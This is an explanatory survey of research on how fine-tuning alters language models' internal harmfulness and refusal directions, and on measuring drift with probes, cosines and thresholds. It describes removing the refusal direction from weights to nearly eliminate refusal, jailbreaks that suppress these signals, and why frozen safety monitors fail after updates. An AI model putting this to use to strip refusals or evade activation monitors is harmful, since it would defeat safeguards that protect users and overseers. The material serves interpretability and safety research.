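# How fine-tuning changes a language model's internal representations of harmfulness and refusal

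## What the harmfulness and refusal directions are

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on new data, usually to give it a skill, a tone or knowledge of some field. The developers of chat models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen train them before release to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and similar harms. Later fine-tuning can weaken this tendency to refuse, on purpose or by accident. The usual test is to send the fine-tuned model a set of harmful requests and count the refusals.

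Counting a model's refusals doesn't show why fine-tuning changed them. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in these numbers that differ between harmful and harmless requests. They have also found patterns that trigger a refusal when strengthened. The two kinds of pattern overlap less than one might expect, so researchers can ask how fine-tuning changed each kind, and whether a model that has stopped refusing still separates harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

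### One request through a chat model

Suppose a user types "tell me how to make a bomb" into Llama 2 Chat. Software wraps the request in a chat template, which adds a marker before it to open the user's turn and a marker after it to close that turn and begin the model's. A tokenizer then splits the whole string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The two tokens that matter here are the last token of the request, in this case "bomb", and the last token of the template, which comes right before the answer.

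The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length depends on the model (1,536 in a small Qwen2.5 model, 5,120 in a larger one). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Leaving out some normalisation steps, for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

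$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the template's last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those probabilities to choose the first word of the answer. If that word is "Sorry", a refusal usually follows.

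Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the request's last token is the first position whose hidden state can reflect the whole request. The template tokens after it are the same for every request. If their hidden states differ between a request about a bomb and one about a cake, attention must have carried that difference over from the request.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the few template tokens that follow the request. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template marker after a request, the model sometimes stopped refusing that request, which suggests that refusal often forms in the template rather than in the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use. At the token where the template ends and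 the answer begins, the number was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At positions inside the text, it was above 33 in the three models with a reported comparison.

### The difference in means

To find a direction, researchers collect harmful requests and harmless ones, run the model on both sets, and record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer $l$ and token position $t$. They average each set and subtract:

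$$v^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l,t)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l,t)}(x)$$

The difference in means is an arrow from the average hidden state of the harmless requests to that of the harmful ones. With the arrow scaled to length one, its dot product with a new request's hidden state is a single number, the projection, which measures how far that request lies towards the harmful side. The sets of requests don't need to be large. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 300 requests of each kind in *HARC*, a paper on tying harmfulness and refusal together.

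Researchers in this field compute both directions with the same formula, but at different token positions. They compute the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at a template token, usually the last one.

Researchers found the refusal direction before the harmfulness direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extracted it from 13 open chat models and ran two causal tests on it. Both tests used steering, which means changing hidden states while the model runs.

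- **Adding.** The experimenter takes a harmless request and adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states at one layer: $x \leftarrow x + \alpha\hat{r}$, where $\hat{r}$ is the direction at length one. A model that would have listed the ingredients of a cake now apologises and declines.
- **Removing.** The experimenter takes a harmful request and deletes whatever part of each hidden state lies along the direction, at every layer and every token: $x \leftarrow x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$. A model that would have declined now answers.

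Adding the direction $\hat{r}$ shows that it is enough to cause a refusal, and removing it shows that refusal depends on it. Editing the weights can make the removal permanent. Because layers act on the residual stream only by adding to it, one can subtract the part along $\hat{r}$ from each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, $W \leftarrow W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal with this edit, without further training.

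The tests matter because any two sets of text have different average activations, and the difference may have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that Arditi and colleagues therefore chose among candidate directions by intervening on the model and checking that refusal went away, rather than by how well each direction sorted the data.

In a more recent experiment, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) steered eight models, each along its own direction at the boundary between prompt and answer. Adding the direction to clean requests raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Subtracting it from requests whose added wording had increased refusal lowered refusal by 0.09 to 0.28. As a control, the paper also tested random directions of the same length, at right angles to the model's own. These changed refusal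 by at most 0.02, so steering in an arbitrary direction with the same strength does not reproduce the effect.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

A well-aligned model refuses nearly everything in the harmful set and answers nearly everything in the harmless set, so the difference between the two averages could reflect the harmfulness of the requests, the model's refusal, or both. For some time, researchers assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

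Zhao and colleagues separated content from behaviour by looking at requests the model handled wrongly: harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused. None of these requests used jailbreaks. At each layer, they located a cluster of refused harmful requests and a cluster of accepted harmless requests, then checked which cluster these requests were closer to.

At the request's last token, the model's mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered lay near other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay near other harmless ones. At the template's last token, the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it answered lay among the accepted requests. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring positions, but the request's last token was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the correct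 side in every model they tested.

Another possible explanation is that the template's last token also encodes harmfulness, and the model misjudges the requests it gets wrong. The summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that clustering alone cannot rule this out. Requests cluster correctly a few tokens earlier, which is evidence against this explanation, though a model could in principle register a request correctly and then lose that information before the last token.

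The angle between the two directions is further evidence. Researchers measure it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Zhao and colleagues report only about 0.1 for Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. But the figure varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions come close to a single axis in the middle layers, around layer 12, and separate most in layers 20 to 28. Their results were similar in five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the directions as "partially distinct" in conversations that work towards a harmful goal over several turns.

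A harmfulness direction extracted from badly matched requests could partly detect how the requests end. The hidden state at a request's last token also carries the identity of that token, and harmful and harmless requests may tend to end in different words or punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token itself explained the projections onto the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Some signal remained after a correction for the token, since the projections of models trained by the same recipe still had a correlation of 0.74. However, the mistakes test above does not by itself rule out that the direction partly detects sentence endings.

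### The reply-inversion test

Steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues could not use refusal to show that the two directions do different things. They needed a task in which recognising harm would lead to one answer and refusing would lead to the opposite answer.

Their solution was to ask the model about the request. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and instructs the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Here the agreeable word goes with harm, and the word that resembles a refusal goes with harmlessness. The experimenter then steers along one of the directions and watches for the reply to flip. Zhao and colleagues give these outcomes for a harmless and a harmful example:

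| The user wants to make | Reply without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the reply as a changed assessment of the request would. Steering along the refusal direction produces "No" in both rows. The cake row is weak evidence, because the model replies "No" without any steering and a direction with no effect would give the same result. The bomb row is stronger evidence, because if the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding more of it should leave "Certainly" in place. Instead, the reply changes to "No", which denies that a bomb could cause harm.

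A reader of the authors' post on the forum LessWrong, jamies, questioned what "refusal" means in this test. The vertical axis of the figure was labelled "refusal rate", but it seemed to show how often the model replied "No", which is an answer rather than a refusal to answer. On this view, the refusal direction did not cause a refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that it mediates refusal at all.

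The authors confirmed that the figure showed the rate of "No". They replied that the direction is named for its function, which is to push the model towards words that express refusal. Those words depend on the context, and are an apology after an ordinary request but "No" after a yes-or-no question. They expected that without the instruction to choose between the two words, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes give an answer close to "No".

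This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it also shrinks the claim.

The refusal direction seems to make the model more likely to use words of refusal, and the test provides no evidence that it represents a decision to decline. This objection does not apply to the harmfulness direction, because its effect on the replies can be described without defining what counts as refusing.

Replication is a bigger worry for that half of the result. Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test on newer models, and steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test that fixed the steering strength and compared the harmfulness direction with random ones. Steering along the harmfulness direction then flipped none of the replies and nudged them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore good for only some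 models.

### Cones and subspaces

Later researchers also doubt that a single direction accounts for refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step, aiming for a vector that would make the model refuse harmless requests when added, and make it answer harmful requests when removed, without changing its answers to harmless ones.

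The same search can look for several directions together. Given $N$ vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ at right angles to one another, a refusal cone is the set of all their non-negative mixtures:

$$R_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Every direction inside the cone is meant to pass the adding and removing tests. The cone excludes negative weights because they would push against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. However, the weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension grew, and they worsened faster in small models.

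Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the expression of another at right angles to it also fell in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction leaves the other's cosine similarity with the hidden states unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition. Gemma 2 2B answered more harmful requests as more of these directions were removed together, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction.

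The experimenters trained all these directions on the same target answers, which they had generated by steering with the difference in means, so the directions may be less distinct than they look. Other evidence is mixed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals over safety and refusals over missing abilities, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

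Harmfulness may also require several directions to represent. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do, and *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports accurate linear classifiers for many subcategories of harm in two models. A single difference in means is still a convenient summary, and most work on fine-tuning uses one. But if fine-tuning weakens that direction, others in the refusal cone may still produce refusals.

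### Kinds of fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This reduces the resources needed for training, but a small addition can still move the hidden states. Chua and colleagues had to re-extract their directions periodically during LoRA training because the old ones gradually stopped fitting the changed model.

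Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data with no harmful requests, such as medical questions or programming exercises. Harmful fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with compliant answers, usually to stop the model from refusing. Either kind of data can be used with either method.

### What a falling refusal rate can mean

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. One explanation is that its internal representations at the request's last token no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The other is that they still do, but this no longer leads to a refusal at the template's last token.

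Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, can suppress either signal without changing the model's weights. Chua and colleagues projected Llama-3.1-8B's activations during successful attacks onto the two directions. An attack that tells the model to play an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. One that hides the request inside computer code suppressed both. A third, which rewords the request until it works, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. The model still complied, so an active refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal.

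Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal largely survives harmful fine-tuning. What a developer should do in a given case depends on whether the model's representation of harm is intact, a distinction that *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also draws for prompts in disguised encodings. If the representation is intact, the developer should repair the link from it to refusal, but if it has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data. The refusal rate is the same 40% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to choose between these fixes.

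## How drift is measured

Researchers measure drift by running the same requests through a model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the hidden states. They want to find out whether the model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or has only stopped acting on it. Any change in the representations of harmfulness or refusal counts as drift. The direction that represents either one can rotate, or the gap between harmful and harmless requests can shrink. The scores within each group can also spread out until the groups overlap, or all the hidden states can shift by the same amount. Most measures detect only some of these changes, so two researchers using different measures could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

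### Frozen and refit readouts

Researchers first extract a direction from the aligned model, which is the chat model as its developer released it. They then either apply that direction unchanged to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, or repeat the extraction on the fine-tuned model and compare the two directions. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method that protects refusal, calls the first approach anchored analysis and the second comparative analysis.

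The same choice arises with probes. A linear probe is a classifier that gives each hidden state $h$ a score,

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

and flags the request as harmful if the score reaches a threshold. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ from labelled examples, and using the difference in means as $w$ gives a simple version of the same thing. A frozen probe keeps its weights, offset and threshold from the aligned model. A refit probe learns new ones from the fine-tuned model's own hidden states.

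If a refit probe can separate harmful from harmless requests, the fine-tuned model still encodes the difference in the layer being probed. If the frozen probe can also separate them, the model encodes the difference in the same way as before, so a monitor built on the old direction could still detect harmful requests. Neither result shows that this information affects the model's answers.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen probes for this reason, and refit probes as a check. At the template's last token, in models that refused less after fine-tuning, the frozen probe kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the classes, and the refit probe kept 67%. Roughly half of the apparent loss therefore came from a change in how the model encodes the information, and a new linear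 probe could not recover the rest.

### Comparing directions and subspaces

The most common comparative measure is the cosine similarity between the old direction $r_0$ and the direction $r_t$ extracted from a later checkpoint:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_0 \cdot r_t}{\lVert r_0 \rVert \, \lVert r_t \rVert}$$

A cosine of 0.87 means the direction has turned by about 30 degrees, and 0.5 means 60 degrees. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, computed the cosine at every layer for several checkpoints of the same training run. They treat an absolute value near 1 as little drift. A completely reversed direction would also have an absolute value of 1, so keeping the sign is safer.

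The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the two vectors, so it would stay at 1 even if fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between the harmful and harmless averages along the original direction. Sampling noise also pushes it slightly below 1 when there is no drift.

Both directions also need to be in the same coordinate system. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared base models with models trained from them, and divided the activations of both by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate. Without this scaling, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result. The unscaled cosines for one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which group of prompts Tsatsos held out.

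An anchored alternative is to project the fine-tuned model's hidden states onto the old direction, which gives $z = \hat r_0^{\top} h$ for each state. For a refusal subspace of $k$ dimensions, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri collect $k$ old directions at right angles to one another as the columns of a matrix $B_0$. They then compute the coordinates of a harmful request within the subspace, and a cosine between the hidden state and its projection:

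$$z = B_0^{\top} h, \qquad \mathrm{Align}(h) = \frac{\langle h,\, B_0B_0^{\top}h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}h\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The length $\lVert z \rVert$ measures how strongly the request activates the old refusal subspace. The alignment score simplifies to the last fraction because $B_0B_0^{\top}$ is a projection, so the score is the ratio of the hidden state's length inside the subspace to its total length. This ratio can fall even if the part inside the subspace stays the same. For example, a state with length 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it has a score of 0.6. If fine-tuning raises the outside length to 6, the score drops to about 0.45.

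To compare whole subspaces, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri extract a new set of directions $B_t$ from the fine-tuned model and compute

$$\mathrm{Drift}(B_0, B_t) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here the singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, after matching their directions as closely as possible, so the drift score is one minus the average cosine. It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. For example, if two planes share one direction and their other directions are 60 degrees apart, the cosines are 1 and 0.5 and the drift is 0.25.

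This score doesn't depend on which basis the extraction returns for a subspace, which is an advantage over comparing directions one by one. But it treats a refusal cone as the whole subspace that contains it. The activations for harmful requests could move towards the edge of the cone, where a small change would take them outside it, without affecting the score. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri therefore also look at how each request's activation is spread across the cone's coordinates.

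They have one further measure, for what happens during training. To a first approximation, a training step changes a hidden state by $\Delta h \approx -\eta \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the fine-tuning task. The interference score is the share of that change which falls inside the old refusal subspace:

$$\mathrm{Interf} = \frac{\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}$$

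In a model with hidden states of length $d$, a change in a random direction would score about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.035 for $k = 5$ and $d = 4{,}096$. A much higher score means that training on the task is pushing the model along the refusal directions. The score has no sign, though, so a step that strengthens refusal can score as high as one that weakens it.

### Separation, ranking and thresholds

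All of these measures can change without the model losing any of its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The direct way to check is to score both kinds and measure how far apart the scores are. The usual statistic is $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. For groups of equal size:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma^2_{\text{harmless}})/2}}$$

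Cao and colleagues divide the frozen probe's $d'$ in the fine-tuned model by its $d'$ in the aligned model, and call the result retention. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the classes as well as before. They score only requests that they did not use to fit the probe, and summarise each model by its median retention over the deeper layers.

Tsatsos uses a similar ratio, the "share kept", which divides the frozen probe's $d'$ in the new model by the $d'$ of a probe fitted on that model. Retention falls both when the old probe no longer points in the right direction and when the classes have only moved closer together. The share kept falls in the first case but stays at 1 in the second, because a new probe would do no better than the old one.

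AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. If the scores in each group follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, the difference between two random scores has mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The chance that it is positive is then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula squeezes large separations together. When $d'$ falls from 4 to 3, AUROC only falls from 0.998 to 0.983. Cao and colleagues reported $d'$ alongside AUROC because their probes started out nearly perfect. At the template's last token, AUROC never fell below 0.981 in any of their fine-tuned models, including those where the frozen probe had lost more than half its separation.

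AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor has to use a threshold. If every score drops by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but harmful requests can fall below the threshold. To judge the threshold, researchers keep it fixed and measure the share of harmful requests the probe catches (the true-positive rate) and the share of harmless requests it flags by mistake (the false-positive rate). Accuracy combines the two rates.

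### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. Harmless requests centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (4, 0), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The aligned model's probe flags any request whose first coordinate is above 2, halfway between the centres. Its $d'$ is 4, and it flags 98% of harmful requests.

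Now suppose fine-tuning makes one of four changes:

- **Rotation.** The harmful centre turns by 60 degrees around the harmless one, to (2, 3.46).
- **Smaller gap.** The harmful centre moves halfway towards the harmless one, to (2, 0).
- **Wider spread.** The centres stay in place and the standard deviation of both groups doubles to 2.
- **Shift.** Both groups move by −2 along the first coordinate, so the centres are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0).

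The cosine compares the old and new differences in means, and the last three columns are for the frozen probe at its old threshold.

| Change | Cosine | Frozen $d'$ | Refit $d'$ | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Rotation | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.921 | 50% | 2% |
| Smaller gap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.921 | 50% | 2% |
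| Wider spread | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.921 | 84% | 16% |
| Shift | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.998 | 50% | under 0.01% |

The rotation, the smaller gap and the wider spread each halve the frozen $d'$, so retention is 0.5 in all three cases. After the rotation, the model still separates the classes as well as before, but along a different direction, so refitting the probe restores the original $d'$. After either of the other two changes, a refit probe does no better than the old one. The refit $d'$ therefore distinguishes the rotation from the other two changes, but the gap and the spread must be reported separately to show which of them changed.

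The shift leaves the cosine, both versions of $d'$ and AUROC unchanged, but the probe now misses half of the harmful requests. Moving the threshold from 2 to 0 fully restores its original accuracy. With the smaller gap, moving the threshold to 1 raises the catch rate to 84% but also raises the false alarm rate to 16%. With the wider spread, 2 is already the best threshold.

Researchers need the projections of both harmful and harmless requests before they can say that a distinction has weakened. The average harmful projection onto the old direction falls from 4 to 2 after each of the three changes (the rotation, the smaller gap and the shift), but the shift doesn't bring the classes any closer together.

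The table's values also rest on the assumption that each group is spread equally in all directions. In that case, if the direction turns by an angle $\theta$, the frozen probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation a new probe would achieve. Tsatsos tested this prediction on four models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Their directions had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, which predicts a share of 0.82 to 0.86, but the frozen probes kept 0.88 to 0.98. One explanation is that part of the turn was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score. The cosine can therefore overstate how much separation the frozen probe loses.

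### Telling a shift from a real loss

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, made a similar comparison with simulated scores. Shifting all the scores left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. Because the scores are simulated, the results don't measure how often fine-tuning causes either problem.

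Fine-tuning shifts probe scores in real models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on harmful examples and took 72 readings with frozen probes across different layers and training runs. AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, but in 49 of the readings accuracy at the old threshold was at most 0.60, on a set where guessing gives 0.50. They measured the shift as the absolute change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the original scores. Larger shifts were associated with lower accuracy at the old threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

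Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports that fine-tuning often makes frozen probes stale, while storing the weights at lower precision rarely does. A probe counts as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, applied this test to 18 comparisons between an older model and its successor and found no stale probes. In 11 of the 18, however, the share of harmless requests scoring above the old threshold had at least doubled or at least halved. Counts of stale probes based on AUROC therefore leave out probes that still rank requests well but need a new threshold.

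To find out which kind of change has occurred, Varshney recommends regressing each request's new score on its old one. A pure shift changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1, while a smaller gap lowers the slope. Cao and colleagues instead split the lost separation into two parts, the decrease in the gap between average scores and the increase in their spread. In models whose refusal had weakened, the gap at the template's last token fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30.

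Shire and Kim tested whether a shift and a change in spread are enough to explain new false alarms. They took each harmless request's old score $f(x)$ and moved and stretched it so that the whole set had the average and standard deviation measured after the update:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mu_1 + \big(f(x) - \mu_0\big)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the average and standard deviation before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities after it. They then counted how many of the adjusted scores crossed the old threshold. The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90% of the 63 combinations of layer and model update, compared with 73% for the shift alone. The difference was larger in the 22 combinations where the rate had moved noticeably, with the full adjustment coming that close in 17 and the shift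 alone in 9. The calculation needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change but not forecast one.

### Measures of the whole representation

Some measures compare entire hidden states without identifying a direction for harmfulness or refusal. The simplest is the distance each request's hidden state has moved, which Cao and colleagues divide by the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the median at the request's last token was 0.54, yet the frozen probe there separated the classes as well as before, so hidden states can move far without affecting a particular distinction.

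Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of the hidden states. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new hidden states, with one row per request, after subtracting the average from each column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 whenever one set of states is a rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled copy of the other. In the worked example, it would be 1 after the shift. It would also be 1 after the rotation, if the rotation carried every individual state with it. In both cases, the old probe misses half of the harmful requests. The directions in which hidden states vary most also dominate CKA, so a change along one minor direction barely affects it.

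Shire and Kim found that CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer they measured, but that the share of harmless requests above the old threshold roughly tripled after the update.

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two sets of hidden states after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible, $\min_Q \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F$, where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. The distance can be small even when the refusal direction has rotated a lot, because the fit undoes the rotation. Researchers can also use the fitted $Q$ to map the new hidden states back before applying the frozen probe. If the drift were only a rotation, the old threshold would then work again. Shire and Kim tried this on nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and the chat model made from it. In six of the nine, the false-positive rate was still off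 its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

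## What can mislead these measurements

A direction can seem to rotate when the model has not changed, because the researcher estimated it from too few requests. It can also seem to survive fine-tuning because it never had much to do with harmfulness. Researchers can catch most of these errors with one extra measurement, often on data they already have.

### Sampling noise

A difference in means is estimated from a limited number of requests, so a second set of requests gives a slightly different direction even in the same model. Suppose we average the hidden states of $n$ requests from each class, harmful and harmless, and each of the $d$ coordinates varies within a class with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each average then has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate. Subtracting one average from the other doubles this variance, and summing over all coordinates gives an expected squared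 distance of $2\sigma^2 d/n$ between the estimated difference and the true one.

Two estimates from separate sets of requests have unrelated noise. Their expected dot product is therefore $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, but the expected squared length of each is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 d/n$. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate cosine for a direction that hasn't changed:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 d/n}$$

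With $\lVert\delta\rVert = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the expected cosine similarity between two independent estimates of the same direction is about 0.55 with 100 requests per class and 0.92 with 1,000. A researcher using 100 requests per class could therefore report a rotation of 57 degrees in a model that has not changed.

Real models can be much less noisy than this example. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Varshney measured $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ at 33 to 61, depending on the layer. Splitting 256 requests per class into two halves gave two directions with a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99, within 0.001 of the formula's prediction. The formula requires the true length of $\delta$, but the estimated length is too large because it includes noise. In one of Varshney's simulations, true separations of 3.0 and 0.5 were estimated as 5.0 and 4.0. Subtracting $2\sigma^2 d/n$ from the squared length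 corrected the estimates to 2.99 and 0.44.

Most drift studies run the same requests through both models, which removes part of the noise. A few unusual requests that pull the average to one side in the aligned model will probably pull it the same way in the fine-tuned model. However, fine-tuning also moves each request's hidden state by a different amount, which adds new noise. The expected cosine for an unchanged direction is therefore between the formula's value and 1.

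A split-half test gives a practical baseline. The researcher randomly divides the requests in half, computes the direction from each half in the changed model, and takes the cosine between the two directions. Repeating this over many splits shows how much the cosine varies. Varshney applied the test to copies of a model with weights stored at lower precision, using 89 requests per class. At 4 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965, while the split-half cosines averaged 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the direction had rotated by more than noise could explain. At 8 bits, the cosine was 0.9999 and Varshney detected no rotation, though the test could detect only a cosine at least 0.01 below the baseline.

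The same test works for fine-tuned models, but it misses small rotations. The baseline is too low because the two halves share no requests and each is smaller than the full set.

### Mismatched requests

Researchers often take harmful requests from AdvBench or HarmBench, which were written to test safety, and harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions. The harmful and harmless requests then differ in length, phrasing and punctuation as well as harmfulness, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

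In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of several chat models to detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the training sources but much less accurate on requests from other sources. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one collection of harmful requests caught only 29% of the requests in HarmBench, and a probe trained on another caught 7.5%. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the training sources.

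The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probes still flagged about 79% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o rephrased the same requests, the probes flagged at most 4% of them. These probes had evidently learned how requests in the harmful collections tend to be phrased. The experiment shows that training a probe on such data is a poor way to isolate a model's representation of harm, but it doesn't show that the models lack one.

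With better-matched data, probes do outperform text-only classifiers. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 in four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts written by other people, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64, so the smallest advantage was only 0.03.

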